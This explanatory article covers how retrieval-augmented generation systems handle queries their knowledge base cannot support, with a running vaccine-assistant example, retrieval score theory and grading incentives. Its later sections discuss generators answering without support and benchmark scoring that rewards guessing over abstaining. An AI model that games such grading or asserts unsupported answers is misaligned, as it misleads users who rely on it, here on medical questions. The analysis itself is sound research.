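# Out-of-domain queries in retrieval-augmented generation: what happens when the knowledge base cannot support an answer

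## What it means for a knowledge base not to support a query

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model receives the user's question together with passages from a fixed collection of documents, called the knowledge base. A language model on its own has no access to an organisation's internal documents, is trained only on data up to some date, and sometimes produces statements that look right but are wrong. RAG is meant to ease these problems without retraining the model. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) also lists as an advantage that the system can link its answers to sources.

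Retrieval-augmented generation depends on the knowledge base holding the answer, and many questions have answers that it doesn't hold. A query is out-of-domain if the knowledge base cannot support an answer to it, whatever the query's topic. Some papers call such queries "out-of-knowledge" or "unanswerable". The system should usually abstain, which means telling the user that the available information does not allow an answer. Support can be missing for several reasons, and the best wording of the reply depends on the reason.

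### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a health agency runs an assistant that uses the agency's leaflets and guidance on COVID-19 vaccines to answer questions. This example is invented, but *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drew on the logs of VIRA, a deployed chatbot on the same subject.

Before anyone asks a question, the agency's engineers index the documents. Software splits each document into passages. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark of conversations with RAG systems, split 7,661 government web pages into 49,607 passages of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close to one another. A database stores each vector with its text.

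When a user types "How long should I wait between the first and second dose?", an embedding model turns the question into a vector as well. The retriever compares it with the stored vectors, commonly by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the *k* most similar passages. This method, called dense retrieval, relies on the assumption, which Barnett and colleagues state explicitly, that passages close in meaning to the query are likely to contain the answer. The engineers choose *k* in advance. Katsis and colleagues chose five because it did considerably better than three and still kept the amount of text manageable.

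The system puts the passages into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and a language model, called the generator, writes the reply. In *MTRAG-UN*, a follow-up benchmark, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) asked the generator for fewer than 150 words grounded in the documents, and told it to reply "I do not have specific information" if it found no answer in them. In our example, one of the five passages gives an interval of eight weeks, and the generator answers "eight weeks".

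Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, write the whole process as a product:

$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}) = P_\phi(\mathcal{D}^r \mid q)\; P_\theta(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}^r)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $a$ the answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the knowledge base, and $\mathcal{D}^r$ the few passages that the retriever $\phi$ returns from it. The term for the generator $\theta$ contains $\mathcal{D}^r$ but not $\mathcal{D}$, so if the five retrieved passages lack the answer, nothing in the generator's input shows whether the other 49,602 passages lack it too.

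### Five queries that the passages do not settle

A query can be far out of domain, as when someone asks the vaccine assistant how to file a late tax return. No document in the knowledge base is about tax, and the five nearest passages might be about booking deadlines. The assistant should tell the user what it covers and, if possible, where to go instead. Some systems handle such queries before retrieval. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. A short call to a language model first screens out sales pitches, job applications and spam, but lets greetings through. No knowledge base supports a reply to "Hello" either, but the assistant should still answer it rather than abstain.

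A **near out-of-domain query** is related to the knowledge base's content but not answered by it. For example, a user asks, "Can I have the vaccine while I'm taking lithium?" and the documents discuss medicines, including blood thinners at some length, but never lithium. Barnett and colleagues single out this situation as the one where a system could be fooled into giving a response. The assistant should say that the documents cover blood thinners but not lithium, and refer the user to a pharmacist. It must not say that there is no interaction. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in a financial setting. Asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system replied that it had raised nothing, although the passages mentioned only 2018 and not fundraising. This is premise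 denial, in which the reply asserts without evidence that something named in the query does not exist.

An outdated knowledge base can support an answer that is false. For example, a leaflet from 2024 offers a booster to everyone over 50, but the agency has since raised the age to 65 and nobody has replaced the leaflet. When a 58-year-old asks whether she can have a booster, the retriever finds the right passage and the generator, following the passage, answers yes. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), a review of the field, rates a stale index as a frequent failure of medium severity. A good reply would give the rule with its date and send her to the current page, but the generator can do this only if it receives the date with the passage. Barnett and colleagues found that adding the file name and passage number helped their generator extract information, and a date could be added in the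 same way.

A knowledge base can also lack information because it is out of date. If regulators approve a new vaccine after the last update, questions about it are near out-of-domain queries. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) use such gaps to create test questions in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They collect recent news articles, have a language model write a question from each, retrieve passages from the older knowledge base, and keep the question if none of those passages answers it.

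In a **retrieval miss**, the knowledge base contains the answer but the retriever fails to find it. Suppose a user asks, "Can I have it in the first trimester?" The guidance says yes, but it was split so that the heading "Pregnancy" is in one passage and the sentence "They can have it at any stage" is in the next. Leung and colleagues show a real case, in which the retriever ranked a passage explaining why the Philippines gets so many typhoons too low because it referred only to "the country". The best remedy is to search again with different words. If that fails, the honest reply is "I did not find this", since "our guidance does not cover this" would be untrue. Even the honest reply is a false refusal, because the system abstains on a query that it could have answered with support.

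Retrievers often miss relevant passages, at least in conversation. Katsis and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question to stand alone, and a dense retriever then found 37% of the relevant passages in its top five results. Their best retriever, Elser, which is sparse, found 52%. It found 89% on opening questions, so later turns account for much of the shortfall. These figures overstate how often the retrieved passages lack the answer, because many questions have more than one relevant passage.

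The term "missing content" has two conflicting uses. Barnett and colleagues use it for questions that the documents cannot answer, while *Engineering the RAG Stack* uses it for information that is in the knowledge base but that retrieval fails to find. These two problems need different fixes. Some test sets also fail to separate them. Rosenthal and colleagues count a question as unanswerable when the annotator could find no relevant passage, and Peng and colleagues check only the passages that their retriever returns. Under either method, an answer that is in the knowledge base but very hard to find would be counted as absent.

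A knowledge base may support only part of a query. A user might ask, "What side effects should I expect, and does my employer have to give me the day off?" when the knowledge base holds leaflets that cover side effects but not employment. A good reply answers the first question and says that the documents contain nothing on the second. A bad reply describes the side effects fluently and never mentions employment. Leung and colleagues asked for the sentences given to two defendants and got only one, with no hint that the other was missing. The corpus did contain the other sentence, but retrieval had failed to deliver it. A partial answer, like a missing one, can therefore result from either a gap in the corpus or a retrieval failure.

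### Two formal definitions

Li and colleagues define the relevance of a query to a knowledge base by how much the documents can help. With $a_{gt}$ for the correct answer, and writing their expectations as probabilities, the definition is:

$$r(q \mid \mathcal{D}) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\left\{\; \sup_{\mathcal{D}^r \subseteq \mathcal{D}} P_\theta(a = a_{gt} \mid q, \mathcal{D}^r) \;-\; P_\theta(a = a_{gt} \mid q) \right\}$$

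The relevance $r$ of a query is the largest increase in the chance of a correct answer that any model in the class $\Theta$ can get from any selection of passages, compared with using no passages. It lies between 0 and 1, since selecting no passages always gives a gain of zero. A query with $r > 0$ is in-knowledge; otherwise it is out-of-knowledge. Because the search covers every subset of the knowledge base, the definition in effect assumes a perfect retriever. Li and colleagues acknowledge that $r$ cannot be computed in general, and they estimate relevance with a statistical test on similarity scores.

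*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the retrieved passages instead. It defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there is a plausible answer $A'$ to $Q$ given the information in $C$. A plausible answer must be of the right kind (a question about a birthplace needs a location), and the context must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer. A context is not sufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The answer may combine several facts, but the context must also contain the links between them. For example, if the only information in the context is that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

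A knowledge base can fully support a query that is underspecified. Suppose one vaccine needs an eight-week gap between doses and another needs a three-week gap, and a user asks about the gap for "the vaccine". Joren and colleagues would call a context that lists both products with their intervals sufficient, because it distinguishes the two readings and contains an answer to each. For ambiguous queries like this, Rosenthal and colleagues want the system to list the options or ask which one the user means, and they count "I don't know" as the wrong reply.

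The two definitions classify the five cases differently.

| Case | Relevance above zero? | Sufficient context? |
|---|---|---|
| Far out-of-domain query | No | No |
| Near out-of-domain query | No, unless a related passage improves a guess | No |
| Outdated knowledge base | No, if the only relevant passage gives the old answer | Yes, unless its date leaves the matter open |
| Retrieval miss | Yes | No |
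| Partly covered query | Depends on whether half an answer counts as correct | No |

The two definitions differ most clearly in the case of the retrieval miss, because the first concerns the whole corpus and the second only the retrieved text. They also differ in the case of the outdated leaflet, because relevance is judged against the correct answer and sufficiency is not. Joren and colleagues deliberately leave the correct answer out of their definition because they want a label that a system can use while it is answering, when the correct answer is unknown. They accept that a sufficient context may contain a wrong answer.

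Relevance also measures how much a document helps a model answer, which differs slightly from whether the document supports the answer. For example, a strong model can always say which virus causes COVID-19 from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights without any passages. No document can improve on a perfect score, so the gain is zero. If $\Theta$ contains only that model, the query is classed as out-of-knowledge even though the first page of every leaflet names the virus. If $\Theta$ also contains a weak model that is right 40% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a leaflet, relevance is at least 0.55.

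The result therefore depends heavily on the class of models, and widening that class is not enough to fix the problem. If $\Theta$ contained every conceivable model, it would contain one that gives the correct answer whenever it receives any passage and never otherwise, and then every query would have a relevance of 1. Even with sensible models, a general passage saying that few medicines interact with the vaccine could make a correct guess about lithium more likely. That would make the query in-knowledge, though no document mentions lithium. Joren and colleagues' definition is better suited to deciding whether an answer is *justified*. Li and colleagues' idea of looking at the whole corpus is still needed to decide what to fix, since the agency should write new guidance if the corpus lacks the answer and repair its search if the answer is there but was not retrieved.

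### Supported and permitted

Whether the knowledge base can support an answer is a separate question from whether the system should be allowed to give it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present the two questions in a grid, though their own detector addresses only support. The replies below are theirs, and the queries are for the invented assistant. We assume its documents include staff guidance on checking vaccination certificates.

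| | Policy allows an answer | Policy forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge base supports an answer** | "When is my second dose due?" Answer from the passages. | "What do staff check on a certificate? I want to fake one." Refuse. |
| **Knowledge base does not** | "How do I file a late tax return?" Abstain or redirect. | "How do I launder money?" Abstain, and perhaps flag the message. |

Any support test would let the certificate question through, and any content filter would let the tax question through, so a team that installs one kind of check and assumes it has both will mishandle one of these questions.

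Safety tests can be misleading when the knowledge base contains nothing relevant to a harmful request. Peng and colleagues point out that a Disney chatbot asked how to commit a financial crime will probably decline because its documents contain nothing on the subject. The refusal looks like good safety behaviour but shows only a lack of data. They argue that testing whether a system refuses requests because they are harmful requires writing harmful requests close to its own subject matter, where retrieval will find something.

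### Unsupported and false

An answer is unsupported if the retrieved passages do not justify it, even if it is true. For example, telling the late filer to contact the tax office is sound advice, but it has no basis in any vaccine leaflet. The 58-year-old, by contrast, got a wrong answer that came with a source and a link.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had people rate 300 replies from a COVID-19 system on a five-point scale. Half the replies were to queries the researchers had classed as in-domain and half to queries they had classed as out-of-domain. Correctness was 4.43 for in-domain queries and 4.38 for out-of-domain ones, a difference well within chance, while relevance to the question fell from 4.71 to 4.37. The raters judged whether replies were true, which doesn't establish that the knowledge base supported them, because a true reply can come from the model's memory with no source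 the user could check.

Leung and colleagues give an example of such a reply. Asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which the documents did not state, their system took $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not the company's total liabilities, and a user who saw only the final figure could not tell.

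## How dense retrieval returns weakly related passages

The vaccine assistant retrieves five passages even for the question about a late tax return, because the retriever sorts all the passages by similarity and returns the first *k*. A sorted list always has a first five, however low the scores are, so the search has no empty result. (Most databases find the top passages by an approximate shortcut, which makes the search faster but doesn't change this.)

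*Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in Walmart's product search. If only one product fits a query and the retriever returns *K*, at least *K* − 1 of the results are irrelevant, and for an out-of-domain query all *K* are.

*Improving Calibration in Deep Metric Learning With Cross-Example Softmax* (Veit and Wilber, 2020) distinguishes top-*k* relevancy from threshold relevancy. Top-*k* relevancy treats the *k* best results as relevant, which suits a search for a document that certainly exists. When nobody knows whether such a document exists, threshold relevancy is more suitable because it treats only results above a fixed score as relevant. A RAG assistant normally takes the top *k* even though it doesn't know whether its knowledge base contains an answer. Adding a minimum score works only if a score of 0.5 means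 the same thing for every query.

### What training does to the scores

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained one encoder for questions and another for passages, using questions paired with passages that contain the answer. For a question $q$ with its right passage $p^+$ and some wrong passages $p_1^-, \dots, p_n^-$ (the "negatives"), training minimises this loss:

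$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score. The fraction, called a softmax, is the right passage's share of the total, and the loss is close to zero when that share is close to one. Most of the negatives are passages already in the batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each question's right passage is also used as a negative for the other 127. *BiXSE* (2025) calls this contrastive loss, InfoNCE, the de facto paradigm for training dense retrievers.

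Now add the same constant $c$ to all of one question's scores:

$$\frac{e^{s^+ + c}}{e^{s^+ + c} + \sum_j e^{s_j^- + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s^+}}{e^{c}\left(e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}\right)} = \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

*Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that several common ranking losses stay the same when a constant is added to every score, a property it calls translation invariance. The constant cancels because, as *RD-Suite* (2023) points out, these losses use only the differences between scores.

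For example, suppose one query gives its right passage a cosine of 0.62 and two wrong passages 0.40 and 0.38, while a second query gives 0.42, 0.20 and 0.18. Encoders that use cosines usually divide them by a small number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses 0.05, which turns the gaps of 0.22 and 0.24 into 4.4 and 4.8. For both queries the right passage's share is then

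$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4.4} + e^{-4.8}} \approx 0.98$$

and the loss is about 0.02. Only a cut-off between 0.40 and 0.42 would separate right from wrong passages for both queries. A third query with scores of 0.32, 0.10 and 0.08 has the same loss again, and it leaves no cut-off that works for all three. Training shapes the gaps between a query's passages, and therefore their order, but it doesn't set the level at which the scores sit.

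The training data also contain no queries for which every passage should score low, because every training question has a right passage. For three of their five datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues discarded questions when none of the top 100 keyword-search results contained the answer. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced the Contriever encoder, describes the training task as recovering the positive document among the negatives.

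Some training losses weaken the argument. *Multi-Field Adaptive Retrieval* (2024) adds a second loss term that compares each passage's own query with the other queries in the batch. Raising all of one query's scores then increases the loss on passages that belong to other queries. A constant still cancels only if it is added to every score in the batch.

Veit and Wilber go further and compare each matching pair with all the non-matching pairs in the batch, whichever query they belong to. In their test on image search with text captions, the area under the precision-recall curve, which here reflects how well one threshold works for all queries, rose from 14.6 to 20.1. The share of captions whose correct image ranked first barely changed, from 25.9% to 27.0%. An encoder can therefore rank about equally well even when its scores are much less comparable across queries, and the usual loss doesn't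 penalise this. Every caption in the test had a matching image, so the experiment doesn't show how the scores behave when nothing matches.

A single score threshold for all queries is at least geometrically possible. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, study embeddings in which every relevant pair scores above a shared threshold and every irrelevant pair scores below it, with a margin on each side. Their main theorem covers any table of queries and documents, including one where some query has no relevant document. They show that a different loss, based on the sigmoid function, reaches its minimum exactly at embeddings of this kind. But the theorem applies to a fixed list of queries, and a deployed encoder also has to embed queries outside that list.

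### One cut-off for every query

The derivation shows that scores may sit at different levels for different queries, and Rossi and colleagues measured whether they do. Using a public encoder, they retrieved 1,000 passages for each of 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real queries from the Bing search engine. They then applied a single cosine cut-off that preserved 95% of the recall. The number of passages left per query clustered at 0 and 1,000. The cut-off removed every passage for only 0.6% of queries, but for many queries it removed none.

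For one query tested by Rossi and colleagues, "how much does right at home pay", only the first of the top ten passages was relevant, but a cut-off on the original scores kept 366 of the 1,000 passages. They trained a small network that reads the query's embedding and rescales that query's scores. A single cut-off on the rescaled scores kept eight passages. Across all the queries, rescaling raised the share of passages removed from 65% to 85% at the same recall.

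The rescaled scores also helped somewhat to identify queries for which the system had retrieved no relevant passage. When the system retrieved only ten passages per query, 30% of queries had no relevant passage among them. Among the queries that lost all their results under the rescaled cut-off but not under the raw one, the figure was about 70%. This is well above the overall rate, but roughly three in ten of these queries still lost a relevant passage. The queries that lost relevant passages tended to contain rare words or misspellings, such as "sydeny climate".

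*Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2023) reports a similar experience from a social network's search engine. For one group of queries, users clicked on results with similarities from 0.2 to 1.0. The engineers replaced the single threshold with separate ones based on country, language and query intent. In some cases they switched off embedding retrieval and used only text matching. Li and colleagues also found that embedding models that are better at retrieving documents aren't necessarily better at detecting unsupported queries, which is what one would expect if training determines how documents rank but not their absolute similarity scores.

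### Topic, wording and the missing answer

Even if scores were perfectly comparable, they would still measure similarity, and a passage can be very similar to a question without answering it. The database stores each passage's vector before anyone asks a question, so one vector has to serve every question the passage might help answer. A passage on vaccines and blood thinners gets a vector that reflects vaccines, medicines and interactions. The question "Can I have the vaccine while I'm taking lithium?" gets a vector close to it, because the two texts differ in only one important word. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck of single-vector retrieval, where a high score may reflect overall relatedness but not a detail in a small part of the text.

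Easy negatives make this worse. If the other 127 passages in a batch are about football, tax and volcanoes, an encoder can find the vaccine passage from its topic alone. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) warns that a model trained on such negatives may fail to tell relevant passages from challenging irrelevant ones. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues' best model used one hard negative per question, a passage that shared many of the question's words but didn't contain the answer. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) took negatives from the same passage as the answer, hypothesizing that they require a model "to go beyond simple topic modeling".

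Training with hard negatives teaches an encoder to rank a passage about lithium above one about blood thinners when the query is about lithium. If the knowledge base has no passage about lithium, the blood-thinner passage still ranks first.

Wording matters as well as topic. The scores in this table are invented, but they show how the two can combine.

| Query to the vaccine assistant | Supported? | Best cosine (invented) |
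|---|---|---|
| "What is the recommended interval between the first and second doses?" | Yes | 0.74 |
| "Is vaccination contraindicated in patients receiving lithium?" | No, near out-of-domain | 0.63 |
| "how long til i can get jab no 2" | Yes | 0.47 |
| "How do I file a late tax return?" | No, far out-of-domain | 0.21 |

A cut-off of 0.30 correctly rejects the tax question but lets the lithium question through. Raising it to 0.65 rejects the lithium question, but also the question about "jab no 2", which the leaflets answer. No cut-off gets all four right, because the wording of the unsupported lithium question is closer to the leaflets than the slang in the supported question is.

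The scores can also fall within a narrow range, so small changes in score can affect which passages pass a cut-off. Cosines run from −1 to 1, but the temperature magnifies small differences so much that training needs only part of that range. With a temperature of 0.05 and 127 negatives that all score 0.4 below the right passage, the right passage gets 96% of the softmax probability. An encoder could therefore keep every score between 0.5 and 0.9 and have almost no loss left. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, mention in passing that a gap of about 0.2 between relevant and irrelevant documents is roughly standard in practice. A difference in wording could easily change a score by that much.

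### Unfamiliar questions and changed words

Karpukhin and colleagues ran an early test of domain shift, a change between the questions an encoder was trained on and those it receives later. They trained one encoder on four question sets and left out a fifth, SQuAD. On SQuAD questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer 51.6% of the time, about 12 points less than the 63.2% for an encoder trained on SQuAD itself. BM25, a standard keyword method that needs no training, reached 68.8%. On Natural Questions, one of the four training sets, the same encoder reached 79.4% and BM25 reached 59.1%.

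Karpukhin and colleagues point out that SQuAD favours keyword search, because its annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and reused its words. This partly explains why BM25 scored highest, but not the 12-point gap between the two dense encoders.

An encoder can also fail on new questions from a familiar source. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two encoders on BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that often share few words with the documents that help answer them. On the training questions, recall (the share of relevant documents retrieved) averaged 0.957 for the smaller encoder and 0.982 for the larger one. The encoders had largely memorised where to place the training questions, and recall on held-out questions from the same categories fell to 0.148 and 0.245.

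To test the effect of wording, Weller and colleagues wrote short documents listing what a person likes and asked questions of the form "who likes X?". They then replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of Qwen3, a large embedding model, fell by 38.9%, and the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%. Dense retrieval handles paraphrase much better than keyword search does, but rewording still worsens its results considerably.

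Scores can fail in the same way when a system uses them to detect unsupported queries. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared several embedding-based detectors. Their accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 on clean COVID-19 queries and from 0.35 to 0.77 on messages from the forum 4chan. Those messages differed in hostility and subject as well as style, so wording explains only part of the drop.

### How much one vector can do

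Researchers disagree about how far the embeddings' geometry is to blame for retrieval misses. Weller and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of dimensions $d$ that an embedding needs. Suppose there are $n$ documents, and for every possible set of $k$ of them some query should rank exactly that set on top, with a score gap of at least $2\gamma$. Then

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

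The proof is a packing argument. Each set of documents needs its own query vector, the gap keeps those vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions.

The limit is mild when *k* is small. With 49,607 passages, the size of the government collection described earlier, $k = 5$ and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 21 dimensions. Common encoders have 768 or more. For a million documents and $k = 1{,}000$, the minimum is 3,296. Bangachev and colleagues also show that a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size is enough for nearly the best possible margin. Dimension alone therefore can't explain why an assistant that retrieves five passages misses the right one.

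Real encoders fail well before the theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues used their "who likes X?" questions to build LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 documents with two relevant ones per question. The embedding models struggled to retrieve even 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the relevant documents in the top two. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly, without a text encoder, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve the relevant documents from those 46.

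To find the source of the shortfall, Wikum and colleagues froze the document vectors of 20 datasets and computed, for each query, a vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal query vectors reached a recall of 95% or more, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. A perfect result is guaranteed when a query has a single relevant passage and all vectors have length one, because a query vector identical to the passage's own always ranks it first. But the ideal vectors did just as well on datasets where queries have several relevant documents, which points to the step from question to vector as the main weakness. They also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

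Other work in 2026 shows that geometry does matter for some queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of tasks in which a single vector's dimension must grow exponentially with task size. Multi-vector models, which keep a vector for each token and match them individually, can avoid this growth. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the relevant documents for held-out questions, compared with 6.8% for a fine-tuned Qwen3.

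### Keyword search, hybrids and rerankers

Keyword search can return nothing, since a passage that shares no word with the query doesn't match. This rarely helps with questions written as ordinary sentences. For example, "How do I file a late tax return?" shares "late" and "return" with a leaflet that tells people to return if they are late for a booster. BM25 scores aren't absolute either, because they add up a weight for each matching word and so depend on how many words the query has and how rare those words are in the collection. A passage that scores zero may still contain the answer in different words.

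Hybrid search combines keyword and dense scores. Karpukhin and colleagues added the BM25 score to 1.1 times the dense score, which raised retrieval accuracy on SQuAD from 51.6% to 66.2% for the encoder that wasn't trained on SQuAD. This is a good reason to use a hybrid, but neither score is comparable between queries, so their sum isn't either. Some hybrids combine only the passages' ranks in the two lists, which discards the scores.

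A reranker reads the query and a retrieved passage together, so it can detect that the passage never mentions lithium. Reading everything together helped on LIMIT, where Gemini 2.5 Pro matched all 1,000 questions correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the questions and all 46 documents at once. Whether a reranker's score is absolute depends on its training. *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes that the popular losses that compare passages with one another are translation invariant, like the retriever's loss. A reranker trained with one of them can sort five useless passages without indicating that they are useless.

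Sigmoid cross-entropy, a loss computed separately for each passage, does determine the absolute level of the scores. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) explains that this loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the score equals the probability that the passage is relevant. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Subtracting 2 from that score lowers the probability to 50% and, for a relevant passage, raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69, so shifting all scores by a constant no longer leaves the loss unchanged.

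This probability is the closest these methods come to an absolute score, and a developer could reasonably set a threshold on it. However, it is reliable only for queries like those in the reranker's training data, and it depends on what the annotators counted as relevant. If they accepted passages for being on the right topic, the blood-thinner passage may still score well for the lithium query. The reranker also scores each passage separately, so the two halves of the split pregnancy guidance could both score low even though together they answer the question.

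## Why the generator answers without support

The generator receives five passages whether or not any of them contains the answer. Engineers can instruct it to abstain when the answer is missing, but that instruction is only text in the prompt, and nothing in the software enforces it. If a user asks "Can I have the vaccine while I'm taking lithium?" and the passages discuss blood thinners, the generator might still reply, "Yes, lithium does not affect the vaccine."

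### Four routes to an unsupported answer

The generator can copy a plausible detail from a related passage. For example, a leaflet for patients on blood thinners may include advice to press on the injection site for two minutes, and the assistant may repeat it to the lithium patient. The error is hard to spot because the advice has a source, but that source is about a different drug.

The generator can also fill the gap from parametric knowledge. This may work for lithium, a drug that many texts discuss, but it works badly for obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that a model can learn spelling from regularities in text but has to memorise each birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20%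 of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An organisation's internal facts may never appear in public text, so parametric knowledge is probably weakest on the questions that the organisation built its assistant to answer.

Some questions have so few possible answers that guessing works fairly often. The lithium question can be answered yes or no. Joren and colleagues give the example "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?", which names its two possible answers. A lucky guess counts as a success in a test that checks only correctness.

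Finally, the generator can answer without support by denying the question's premise. For example, a user asks about a vaccine that regulators approved after the agency's last update, and the assistant replies that no such vaccine exists. None of the five passages mentions the vaccine, and the assistant treats that absence as evidence that it doesn't exist.

It is rarely possible to tell from the reply alone which route produced it. "Lithium does not affect the vaccine" could be a stretched reading of the blood-thinner passage, a recollection from training or a guess. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the passages and ask again. If the reply stays the same when the passages are removed, they probably weren't its source. If the researcher alters a detail in a passage and the reply changes to match, the generator was copying from that passage.

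### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring is a main reason why models keep guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If the generator's best guess about lithium has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $p$ for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero.

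Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this all-or-nothing grading and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. They also point out that all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess when retrieval turns up nothing useful.

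Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The test-taker should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

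For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A generator with a 60% chance of being right about lithium would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 75% it would break even, and at 90% it would expect 0.6 points. (The preprint prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a 67% chance upwards.)

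*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with $1-t$ points for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. It cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but no estimate of how likely it is to be right. A generator that estimates a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 50% will answer at any threshold below 0.95, although it should abstain at any threshold above 0.5.

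The penalty also does not by itself keep a system within its knowledge base, because it applies only to false answers, and an unsupported answer can be true. If the generator is correctly 90% sure from its training that lithium is harmless here, a threshold of 0.75 rewards it for answering, even though no passage mentions lithium. To discourage unsupported answers, graders would have to deduct points for them even when they are true.

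The algebra is not in dispute, but the preprint has no training experiment to show that all-or-nothing benchmarks made current models guess. It supports that causal claim with the survey of benchmarks and a comparison with students who bluff in exams. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still argues that accuracy scores inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI, where three of the preprint's four authors worked when they wrote it, puts the causal claim more cautiously. Its *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically except for the penalty on errors, then compare how often each one guesses.

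Other researchers have put the penalty into the prompt of a trained model. A penalty of $\lambda$ points makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In one condition of *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the prompt told models that a wrong answer would lose them 100 points, so they should have answered only when more than 99% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty, kept the rest of the prompt fixed and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer, so that each decision could be compared with the threshold implied by the penalty. These experiments test whether a model responds to an incentive in its prompt, but they can't settle whether training created the habit of guessing.

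### Sorting replies by what the passages contained

A RAG system may answer wrongly because the retrieved passages lacked the answer or because the generator misread passages that contained it. Joren and colleagues separated these causes by labelling each context as sufficient or insufficient and examining the replies in each group.

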